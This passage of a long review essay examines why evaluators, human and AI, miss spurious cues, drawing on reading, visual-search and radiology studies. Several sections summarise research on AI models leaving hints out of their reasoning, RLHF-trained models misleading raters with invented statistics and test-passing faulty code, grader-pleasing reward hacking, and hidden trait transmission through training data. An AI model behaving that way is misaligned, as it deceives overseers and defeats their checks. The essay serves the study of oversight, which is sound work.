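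An evaluator who doesn't know which word matters would have to rely on the word's meaning to catch her attention. Johnson, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence from partially valid cueing that words are processed serially*, tested how many words people can understand at once. They showed 11 people two words for about 17 ms, followed by strings of consonants that cut off further processing. People had to say which of two categories, such as clothing or transport, one of the words belonged to. A coloured line marked where this word would probably be, and was right 80% of the time.

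People chose the correct category in 77.8% of trials when the line was correct and 50.8% when it was wrong, which is no better than guessing. If they had divided their attention optimally between the words, they should have scored about 60.6% when the line was wrong. They apparently understood only one of the words, so an odd word probably can't attract attention through its meaning before the reader gets to it.

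Pictures may be different. *Extra-foveal Processing of Object Semantics Guides Early Overt Attention During Visual Search* reports that an object unrelated to those around it, such as a fork among vehicles, is easier to identify before people look directly at it. *Target templates specify visual, not semantic, features to guide search* describes it as uncertain whether meaning guides attention, because objects in the same category usually also look alike.

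Ordinary reading differs from search because readers go through the text in order. According to *EMTeC*, a collection of eye-movement recordings, their eyes rest on one point for 200–250 ms and then jump about seven to nine letters ahead. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, report that skilled readers look directly at most words and largely process the ones they skip. The engineer with the bone-age network might never look at the corner of an X-ray, but someone who reads a whole report will reach the sentence that matters. Search slopes may therefore matter little for careful reading, though they could still matter when someone skims a long document.

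### A stray sentence in a radiology report

Readers can miss a whole sentence. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave four written radiology reports to 90 physicians who were not radiologists but worked in fields that use such reports. The physicians had three minutes per report to describe any abnormalities, grade how serious the findings were and suggest what to do next.

One report contained an extra sentence between two statements about the patient's bones. For 46 physicians, chosen at random, the sentence described a normal eye examination: "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light." The other 44 got a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning them not to blink. Only 10 of the 46 (22%) noted the eye examination, while 33 of the 44 (75%) noted the television quote. Colleagues found the inserted text readily when the researchers asked them to look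 for it.

The sentence was therefore easy to see, and most of the failures probably occurred at the second step, attending to it. But some physicians may have noticed the eye examination and not mentioned it, because the instructions asked for abnormalities and the pupils were normal. Kates and colleagues didn't ask anyone directly about the sentence, so the 22% may be too low.

Some physicians noticed the cue but failed at the last step, which was to judge it a problem. Of the 43 who noted either sentence, only one wrote that they would contact the radiology department, and another wrote "ha, ha, ha" and drew a smiley face.

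Faculty physicians were not significantly more likely than residents to note the sentence (17 of 28, or 61%, compared with 26 of 60, or 43%), and specialties didn't differ significantly either. But these groups are too small to show that experience doesn't matter. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 5 points higher among residents to about 39 points higher among faculty.

In the experiments with moving shapes, people were more likely to notice an unexpected object if it looked like the ones they were following. The physicians were following medical statements, but they missed the medical sentence more often. Someone reading every sentence has no separate group of items to ignore, so whether they notice a sentence may depend on how well it blends in with its neighbours.

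### Errors that readers correct without noticing

Readers also overlook errors in single words, even when they expect errors. When 51 students read sentences one at a time and then said whether anything was wrong, they noticed a repeated noun 90% of the time but a repeated "the" only 46% of the time. They noticed a missing "the" 68% of the time. Even when their eyes landed on both copies of "the", they missed the repetition about a third of the time.

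One explanation is that readers treat a text as a message that may have picked up mistakes on the way, and work out what the writer probably meant:

P(intended | read) ∝ P(intended) × P(read | intended)

The first factor on the right is how likely the writer was to intend a particular sentence, and the second is how likely that sentence was to become the words on the page. Huang and Staub give the example "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which readers tend to understand as if it contained "to" before "the daughter".

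Suppose writers mean something this strange once in 1,000 sentences and accidentally drop a "to" once in 100 (both numbers are invented). The dropped word then has a weight of 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.010, and the strange meaning has a weight of 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001. A reader would be about 91% confident that the "to" was missing. If one sentence in 20 were strange, her confidence would fall to about 16%. Huang and Staub describe an experiment with a similar result, in which people corrected implausible sentences less often when the other sentences were often implausible too. Rare oddities are therefore easier to miss, as rare targets are in visual search, although the mechanism may differ.

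Readers who miss an error generally show no reaction to it in their eye movements. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* suggests that they may correct a mismatch before becoming aware of it. Eye tracking could show that an evaluator had reached a word, but probably not that she had registered something wrong with it. By contrast, the clinicians who missed lung nodules had often kept looking at them.

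People can also read a word correctly and still fail to check it against what they know. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although many of them know it was Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in four experiments with 914 people (*Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, 2020). Half of the 40 questions contained a wrong name or term, and people could always choose an answer such as "This question can't be answered in this form". In an experiment that also tested their knowledge, people missed the error in 52% of the altered questions for which they knew the correct fact.

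Offering money hardly helped. People who could earn up to €12 fell for an average of 7.8 of the 20 altered questions, compared with 8.9 for people who earned nothing extra. Those offered money chose "don't know" more often but didn't give significantly more correct answers, so the money seems to have made them more cautious but no better at spotting the wrong word.

In terms of the four steps, people saw the word "Moses" and attended to it enough to read it, but didn't judge it to be wrong. People are much more likely to miss a wrong word when it fits the question well. In the original 1981 study, which Speckmann and Unkelbach summarise, people fell for about half of the altered questions, but the illusion vanished when the question named Nixon. Moses fits the question, as the eye examination fit its context, while Nixon stands out much as the television quote did.

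How well a word or sentence fits its context might therefore be a better predictor of what readers miss than any visual measure. Researchers could easily calculate this fit, because language models can estimate how predictable each word is. The measure would need testing on cues that models actually rely on, because a word can be correct and still be a spurious cue.

### Looking for planted words in a text classifier

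User studies with text classifiers are much rarer than those with images. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted cues in film reviews and trained a classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. There were three types of cue:

- Adjectives: they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into favourable reviews.
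- First names: they replaced the names in favourable reviews with one of six common ones.
- Pronouns: they left male pronouns only in favourable reviews and female pronouns only in unfavourable ones.

Nine graduate students who had worked with similar models then tried to identify the cues. Each did three tasks, with a different type of cue and a different type of explanation each time. For each task, they looked at ten reviews the classifier had misclassified, and they could enter their own text to see how the classifier responded.

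| Explanation | Accuracy in identifying the cue | Matched the cue to the right label | Average number of tests | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Important words highlighted in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Important words highlighted in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

When shown whole training reviews, most of the students gave up early, because nothing singled out the planted words from the hundreds of others on the screen. Students who identified a cue nearly always knew which label it went with, so their main difficulty was noticing the right word. In contrast, people who looked at pictures of Peekies and Stretchies often noticed the colour but failed to link it to the network's answers.

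The comparison isn't quite fair, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues had told the students that they were looking for specific words that went with favourable or unfavourable reviews. The students also had only two labels to choose from and could test their guesses. An evaluator without this information would probably do worse at both steps. The study had nine participants and gives no separate results for adjectives, names and pronouns, so it also can't show which kind of word is easiest to miss.

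The researchers themselves had similar trouble with a classifier that detects abusive tweets. They read the most influential training tweets and found nothing obviously wrong. They discovered that the classifier relied on punctuation and on words such as "you", "is" and "the" only after software counted the most important words across many tweets. Hiding "the" changed the classifier's answer for 12.7% of the tweets they tested, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

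Function words can create a perceptual mismatch in text. Readers pay so little attention to "the" that they often miss a second copy of it, while a classifier can use it like any other word. Looking at a few explanations may not correct the impression that such words don't matter. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) checked the conclusions someone might draw from one explained film review, in which "memorable" had a high importance score and "for" had almost none. Across the dataset, more than a third of the common function words had non-negligible scores. Words more positive than "memorable" scored at least as high as it did only 3.1% of the time. An evaluator who read that one explanation correctly but generalised from it would make a mistake at the linking step.

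Some textual cues are sentence patterns rather than particular words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that a model that answers yes-or-no questions responded to the form "Is X the same as Y?" When they changed "the same as" to "different from", every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did. Highlighting a few words can't show this clearly, much as a heatmap can't show that a background is blurred. The researchers found the pattern by noticing that the most influential training questions had the same form as the test question.

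### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A classifier's explanation usually comes from a separate method, but a language model can explain its own answer and may leave out a hint that changed it. According to Young, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In his own experiment, Young tested models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. He measured acknowledgement of the hint in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software looked for telltale words such as "professor", and three other language models voted on the cases where it found none.

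| Hint | Acknowledged according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged according to the word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

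In about four cases out of ten, the reasoning seems to have mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A reader could notice this cue, but the text would give her little help in linking it to the answer and might even make her less likely to do so. Young didn't check the judgements against human ones, so the four-in-ten figure is uncertain.

When the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, detection fails at the first step. Even a reader who noticed every word would miss about 64% of the cases with the previous-answer hint, going by Claude Sonnet 4's judgements. No theory of attention, clearer layout or more careful reader can address this, because the limit on detection depends on the model rather than the evaluator.

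Whether the hint is visible also depends on which text the evaluator reads. On average, a word search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. An evaluator who read only that model's answers could not find the hint, and one who read the full reasoning might still overlook it.

If the evaluator also has the question, she can see the hint, but the linking step fails. She can see that the question mentions a professor, but she can't tell from a single answer whether the professor made any difference. One of Young's hints was even harder to notice, because it moved the wrong option to position A. Nobody could recognise this from one question, although someone who compared many questions and answers might.

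*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes the reverse situation, in which the cue is in the reasoning but the model doesn't disclose it afterwards. The experimenters inserted thoughts into the models' reasoning, such as one about leaving out Lincoln, and this reliably changed the answers. The models almost never disclosed the influence of extreme thoughts. They disclosed the influence of plausible ones more often, though still not reliably. An evaluator would usually have to read the reasoning itself to find the inserted thought.

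The rates at which models acknowledge hints vary too much between studies to describe models in general. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39%, and Young later found 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more answers as acknowledgements. Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning was longer when it left out the hint, but Young found no consistent relationship, so an evaluator can't use length to tell whether a hint was left out.

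How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarises, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Spurious cues often help a model reach the right answer during training, so an evaluator may be least likely to read about them while they still lead to right answers. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

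Young found no strong relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. The newer of the two DeepSeek models acknowledged them more often than the older one, but that is only one comparison. The models he tested date from early 2026 or before, so they may not represent the most capable models at the end of the year.

### Signals that nobody can read

Sometimes the text contains all the information, but people can't use it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers developed the same preference, provided it started from the same base model.

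The numbers affect the model during training rather than its answer to a particular input, so this isn't cue reliance in the usual sense. But someone checking the training data could read every number and find nothing about owls, much as the radiologists could examine every part of an X-ray and not see the patient's race. The failure is again at the first step. An omitted hint could become visible if the model mentioned it, but here the checker already has the whole signal in front of her, and looking harder wouldn't help her recognize it.

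### Raters misled by models trained on approval

The cues discussed so far happen to be hard to notice, but training can also favour outputs whose faults people don't notice. Many developers train language models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers the second scores highly. If raters overlook certain errors, answers with those errors can earn high scores.

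Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affects the people who check the answers. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each computer program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

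People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, rather than using human ratings directly. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, and the share of all their judgements that were mistaken.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | All mistaken judgements, before → after training |
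|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more of the models' outputs after training, but the models had barely become more accurate. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program after the models were trained and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often.

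At a typical reading speed of 250 ms per word, the readers could read about 720 words in three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 3,750 words, so they could read only about a fifth of a passage. This helps explain why they made so many mistakes even before the training. It doesn't explain the increase by itself, because the time limit stayed the same.

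The trained models gave readers fewer signs that something was wrong. An untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which people noticed. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, supporting it with invented statistics or by quoting the passage selectively. Each sentence fitted its surroundings, as Moses does in the question about the Ark. People see and attend to an invented statistic, but they fail at the last step because they don't judge it to be a problem. If the passage contains contrary evidence that they never reach, they fail at the step of attending to it.

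When people ran the programs, they often saw no sign of the error. Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the untrained model typically failed the first. The error was still in the code, but the trained model wrote more tangled programs, so people relied more on their tests. They failed mainly at linking, because they could see the code but couldn't connect any part of it with a wrong output.

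These raters judged whether outputs were correct and did not look for cues that a model relied on. The experiment also used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and short time limits. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which tests models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, still describes the work of Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result. It also summarises research on a much larger model whose reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader in 27% of episodes. An automated audit found that model about as well aligned as before. This suggests that larger models can also learn habits that standard checks miss, but it doesn't show how often people would accept their wrong answers.

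## Can instructions, displays or AI evaluators catch what people miss?

The engineer checking the bone-age network could get help from a colleague who tells her what to look for or gives her a checklist, from software that marks parts of the X-rays, or from an AI model that checks the same images. Psychologists have tested instructions, checklists and marked images, but mostly on people searching for targets they already knew about. Help may work less well for cues that nobody has described.

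### Instructions and checklists

Instructions seem to help most when they name a feature that people can see without looking straight at it. Madinei, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026), in *Feature-Based Language Guidance Facilitates Visual Search in Humans*, asked six people whether a set of five similar objects included a particular one. Some instructions mentioned only a fine detail, such as "clock with time 5:54". Others added a feature visible from the corner of the eye, as in "star-shaped clock with time 5:54". The added feature raised the area under the curve (AUC) for detecting the target from 0.74 to 0.89 and reduced the distance between the target and the closest point people looked at from 3.0 to 1.9 degrees of visual angle. The study was very small, but its result fits the prediction of Guided Search, because the added feature gives people a better guiding template.

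Telling the engineer to look for white letters in the corner should therefore help her more than telling her to look for hospital markings. But anyone who can give her the first instruction already suspects the tag and could test for it. A general warning about spurious signals doesn't require suspecting a particular cue, but in Adebayo and colleagues' user study it seemed to make people more cautious without making them better at identifying the faulty networks.

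A checklist of broad categories is a compromise. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) studies a task in which people memorise specific pictures and categories, such as animals or hats, then look for any of them among other objects. The categories stand in for the unexpected problems that radiologists should report while looking for something else. In an earlier version of the task, category targets appeared in 10% of trials, and people missed 36.6% of them, compared with 3.6% of the specific pictures.

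Nartker and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They regularly inserted a display with a red box around one object and asked whether it was a target. People recognised 98% of the category targets in the boxes but missed as many as before in the ordinary displays.
- They asked people to give separate answers for the specific pictures and the categories. This didn't help much either.
- They made people confirm, for every display, whether each target on a checklist was present. Misses of category targets fell markedly, but people took much longer.

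Someone who didn't know about the tag could still write the engineer a checklist, which might include written marks, borders, sharpness, brightness and the position of the hand. If each item took three seconds (an invented figure), checking 200 X-rays against a ten-item list would take her 100 minutes. The list would also only help her notice the tag, and she would still have to link it to the answer "pre-puberty". She could do both at once by sorting the X-rays by the network's answer and going through the list once for each group instead of each image.

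### Making rare targets more common

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so another remedy is to add more targets. Many countries do this in airport security, where software inserts fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and notifies the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 students who looked for a T among Ls. Only 25 of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on these displays.

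The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback. For some students, all 50 contained a T and came at random points in the session, which raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Other students got the extra displays in one block, half of them with a T, which raised the overall share to about 17%. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

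In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. The more often the extra displays contained one of these letters, the more they helped people find that letter. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people's attention went more to items that resembled the frequent target, which may explain the benefit. People didn't check more items or become readier to say "yes". A fourth experiment suggested that the extra displays work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

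An organisation could similarly include models with planted cues among those its evaluators check. Going by these results, planting tags would make evaluators better at noticing tags but would do little to help them notice a blurred background. The red boxes may have failed for the same reason, since animals and hats share few simple features that could guide attention. The boxes also removed the need to search.

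Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that did not reduce the low-prevalence effect, such as making people wait before answering and showing half of the items at a time. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that telling people which parts of the display they had not looked at did not help, although the paper cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had never looked near more than a third of the cancers they missed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports more success with changing people's motivation and what they are told about their performance.

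In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, the effect disappeared when people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. It came back when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Becker and colleagues consider the first version impractical for airports, because screeners would have to pick out a suspicious item in every bag.

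It might be more practical for evaluating models. The engineer could name the property of the X-rays that seems least relevant to bone age, whether or not she thinks the network uses it. She could then add or remove that property and see whether the answers change, rather than rely on her own judgment. A false alarm would mean only one unnecessary test. However, unlike the engineer, people in the experiment knew which target the item should resemble.

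### Marks that draw attention away

Some radiologists use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reviews experiments on CAD by Trafton Drew and colleagues and by Kunar's group. People miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but when it marks the wrong area or fails to mark a cancer, they miss more than they would without it.

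One explanation is that a mark makes people search the marked area first and the rest of the image less thoroughly. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses the possibility that a misleading mark makes people stop searching too soon. Marks may also affect how people judge what they find. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people who found a cancer were more likely to call it benign when the software had marked something else. The same laboratory has seen this in some of its other experiments but not all.

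Patterson and Kunar tested whether people still rely too much on cancer-detection software when it puts no marks on the image. They gave 152 people 300 mammograms each, 30 of which contained a cancer. In two of their four experiments, a message beside the image warned of cancer on some mammograms, and the others had no message. In the other two, the mammograms without a warning had a message saying that cancer was absent or unlikely. People still relied too heavily on the software. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present") and appeared only as a warning.

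Some reliance on the warnings was reasonable, because cancer was more likely when one appeared. The software marked 20 of the 30 mammograms with a cancer and 90 of the 270 without one, so the chance of a cancer was 18% (20/110) with a warning and 5% (10/190) without. Software that finds most of the targets also makes targets even rarer among the images it doesn't mark, so the low-prevalence effect could contribute to the misses.

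A heatmap is also a set of marks, so it could have the same drawback. If it highlights the tag, the engineer will probably notice the tag sooner. If it highlights only the wrist, she may pay less attention to the corners than she would have with the plain X-ray. Let m₀ be her chance of missing a cue without a heatmap, m₁ her chance with a heatmap that highlights the cue, and m₂ her chance with one that doesn't. If heatmaps highlight the cue in a proportion q of cases, they reduce misses overall only if

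q m₁ + (1 − q) m₂ < m₀

which, if m₂ is larger than m₁, means that q must be greater than (m₂ − m₀) / (m₂ − m₁). With invented miss rates of 50% without a heatmap, 20% with a good one and 70% with a bad one, q must be above 0.4. In Adebayo and colleagues' comparisons, heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well but hardly highlighted the blur. The same heatmaps could therefore help with tags and make blur even easier to miss.

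Nobody in the CAD experiments saw a heatmap, and the engineer may depend on a heatmap even more than a radiologist depends on a CAD mark. A CAD mark indicates where a cancer may be, so the radiologist can check it against the tissue underneath, but the engineer can't check what the network used by looking at the bones. People may also rely too heavily on written explanations, as they did on a message.

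Two precautions from radiology would be easy to copy. The first is to read the image alone before turning on the software's marks. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains that this preserves the radiologist's usual systematic search, and Patterson and Kunar report that it gave the best results in laboratory studies. However, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* mentions researchers who think this order has drawbacks. The second precaution is a warning that the software makes mistakes. A mild warning made no difference in the experiments on framing, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance.

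### Do AI models find the same searches hard?

Language models that accept images could act as second evaluators. They would be less useful if they had trouble with the same searches as people.

*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) tested several models and 90 people on classic visual search tasks. The models had to say which quarter of an image contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o found a digit in a unique colour 85% of the time, however many other digits there were. People show a similar pattern when a target pops out. When the digits all had the same colour, or when only a combination of colour and shape identified the target, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the number of digits rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 matched people less closely.

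The researchers also trained GPT-4o on examples of the harder search. A hundred examples improved its accuracy substantially, even in displays with more digits than it had seen in training, but the target still didn't pop out.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, compared three small Google models with 1,250 people. Both the models and the people had to say whether an image contained a plain yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes, a plain yellow cube. The test covered nine types of search, each in two and three dimensions, with 4 to 256 items. In the largest displays, the models' error rates correlated at 0.88 with people's response times and at 0.87 with people's error rates. With all display sizes combined, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.82, respectively.

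These are rank correlations across 18 combinations of search type and dimension. They show that models and people mostly had trouble with the same types of search, but not that they missed the same targets. There were also clear differences:

- Adding blue circles to a display of yellow circles and blue squares made the search easier for people, probably because they could ignore everything blue. It made the search harder for the models.
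- In some hard searches, the models gave nearly the same answer every time. In one three-dimensional search, they were almost always right when there was no target but missed up to 79% of the targets.
- People did best near the centre of the screen. The models did about equally well everywhere.

Because of the last difference, a model could help the engineer, who may not look at the corners of an X-ray. But these were all inexpensive 2025 models from one company, and they answered without reasoning first.

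*Do vision-language models search like humans?* covers more capable models that do reason. A model has no response time comparable to a person's, so the study counts the tokens it produces before answering. GPT-5.5 used about the same number of tokens to find a letter in a unique colour however many letters there were, but when both colour and shape mattered, it used more tokens as letters were added. This pattern resembled people's response times.

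Each extra letter slowed people's searches more when the target was absent (25.7 ms) than when it was present (9.2 ms). GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, using 2.94 more tokens per extra letter when the target was absent and 4.98 more when it was present. It may have used tokens to confirm a target it had already found, and answered "no" without checking every letter. Claude Opus 4.8 used so few tokens that its effort is hard to measure.

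Both models could also count up to four Ts among Ls almost perfectly, even in crowded displays. People who find one target are more likely to miss the next, so a model might be better than people at continuing to search after finding the first fault. However, the models were asked for a count, which made it clear that there might be more than one target.

### Search asymmetries

Asymmetries are a stricter comparison, because the two searches use the same items with the roles reversed. The results so far conflict.

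Burden and colleagues showed GPT-4o shaded discs that looked like balls lit from one direction, and asked it to find the one ball lit from the opposite direction. It found 73% of the balls lit from below but only 55% of those lit from above. People also did better with balls lit from below, perhaps because they are used to light coming from above.

People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones but have more trouble finding a vertical bar among tilted ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 instead had the most difficulty when every bar was vertical and the question was whether any was tilted. GPT-5.5 always answered correctly but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when every bar was tilted and the question was whether any was vertical. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 51 of 100 cases, compared with 96 of 100 for the opposite question. In the other 49, it reported a tilted bar that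 wasn't there.

The two questions also used different words, "tilted" and "vertical", which could account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this kind of search, so we have no large comparison to settle the matter. For now, we can't assume that a model will easily rule out an oddity that stands out to people.

### Findings that a model leaves out

A model can also omit a finding it is able to report because its instructions focus on something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When told to report every significant finding, four models mentioned the life-threatening problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening problem in 8%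 of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None of the models mentioned it when told to report only the nodule.

Shin got similar results by adding a yellow star or a faint disc to images, most of which were chest X-rays. Both GPT-4o models reported the star in most of the images when asked to describe everything, but never when asked to count pairs of ribs.

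More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding in every usable answer to the narrow instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted it almost every time. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned the finding, and did so in 96% of cases even when the instructions forbade mentioning it and counted doing so as a failure.

Shin compares this to inattentional blindness, where a task also causes people to miss the gorilla. Shin argues that the comparison holds even if the models are only following instructions, because instructions also direct people's attention in the gorilla experiment. But many people who miss the gorilla are surprised to see it later, whereas a model that omits a finding may have detected it and left it out as irrelevant to the request. In either case, the engineer receives a report that doesn't mention the problem.

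The remedy was to have a second model check the reports. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on 24 of the scan descriptions and never mentioned the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each report and the original description, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It flagged the omission in all 24. It also raised a false alert on 3 of 24 descriptions that contained no dangerous finding, though it didn't invent an acute problem in any of them.

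With only 24 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. False alerts would also outnumber correct ones if problems were rare. If 1% of 1,000 reports left out a dangerous finding and the second model caught them all, it would raise 10 correct alerts and about 124 false ones.

The experiment doesn't show that a second model was needed. GPT-4o mini itself reported nearly all of the dangerous findings when asked an open question, so asking it again with a broader question might have worked just as well. The descriptions also stated the findings in words, and a collapsed lung is obviously a problem. A critic that flags medical emergencies could still ignore a cue that looks harmless, such as a hospital tag.

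### Errors that AI evaluators overlook

Developers already use models to grade the work of other models. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four such evaluators: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. The researchers took good answers to questions about images, as well as good computer-generated images, and inserted an error into each. For example, a Dalmatian might become a Labrador, or a shadow might point towards the light. The table gives the range of failure rates across evaluators and prompts.

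| Method | What counts as a failure | Errors in text answers | Errors in generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one output at a time | The score doesn't change | 25–48% | 32–56% |
| Compare the good and faulty versions | The evaluator doesn't choose the good version | 12–23% | 18–36% |
| Score an output with a good version for reference | The faulty version gets full marks | 15–22% | 22–30% |

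Comparing two versions worked best, but the engineer can't do this for the hospital tag because she has no untagged copies of the X-rays and wouldn't know to make any.

Having the evaluators score a list of criteria separately also reduced failures, but it made them more sensitive to harmless changes. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score for 68% of the text answers with a real error and 57% of those with a harmless change. With separate criteria, it did so for 72% and 64%, so it was no better at telling errors from harmless changes.

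More reasoning did not reliably help either. Evaluators sometimes described an error in their written justification without lowering the score. The engineer should therefore read an AI evaluator's comments as well as its scores, although Khan and colleagues found only a few extra errors this way.

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults at judging whether portraits were photographs or AI-generated. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-generated portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated.

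The models gave a reason for each answer, most often that the face looked too smooth. When they gave this reason, they were right 24.4 percentage points more often than usual for AI-generated portraits, but 77.6 points less often than usual for real photographs. They cited smoothness when they had classified a face as AI-generated, whether or not it was. "AI-generated" verdicts that mentioned smoothness were right about 12 points more often than those that didn't, so the reason had some value, but it can't show which cue led to the verdict.

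An engineer who asks an AI evaluator what the bone-age network relies on could get a similarly plausible answer. The evaluator might say "the shape of the growth plates", which would fit a correct classification even if the network had used only the tag. The engineer would have to test the answer by changing the X-rays.

### When a second evaluator helps

Adding an evaluator improves coverage only if it catches cues that the first one misses. Suppose half of the cues are easy and half are hard, and that each of two evaluators misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each evaluator misses 50% overall. If they worked independently on cues of equal difficulty, they would both miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But because they find the same cues hard, they both miss

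½ (0.1 × 0.1) + ½ (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.41

or 41%. If the cues that are hard for one were easy for the other, they would both miss only 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

Zhang and colleagues found that people and models have trouble with similar types of search, and 15 of the 19 models in the portrait study, like people, had more trouble with ChatGPT's portraits than with those from another generator. Models also differ from people in ways that could be useful. They perform evenly across the image, and networks use fine detail that people ignore. None of these studies measured how often a person and a model miss the same spurious cue.

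A second person may not add much. Becker and colleagues report mixed results on whether having two people search reduces the low-prevalence effect. Two readers can still catch more than one reader would, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But two engineers with the same training would probably both study the growth plates and ignore the corners.

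An AI evaluator might rely on the same cue as the model it is checking, because networks often share cues that people don't use, as Dujmović and colleagues found with fooling images. If the evaluator had also learned to associate the tag with young children, its answers would match the bone-age network's and it would not flag a problem.

An organisation could measure the overlap by planting cues in several models and recording which ones each evaluator misses. It could then calculate error consistency (κ), the measure that researchers use to compare people's and models' mistakes. In the example above, κ is 0.64 when both evaluators find the same cues hard and −0.64 when they find opposite cues hard. The evaluator with the lowest miss rate may not help the engineer most. One that misses 50% of the cues but finds the ones she overlooks would help her more than one that misses 40%, all of which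 she misses too.

False alarms also accumulate. If the engineer wrongly flags 10% of sound models and the AI evaluator independently wrongly flags 12%, at least one of them will flag about 21% of sound models. That may be acceptable if someone can test each suspected cue by changing it and observing the output, but it would be a serious problem for a cue that nobody can isolate, such as the information about race in X-rays.
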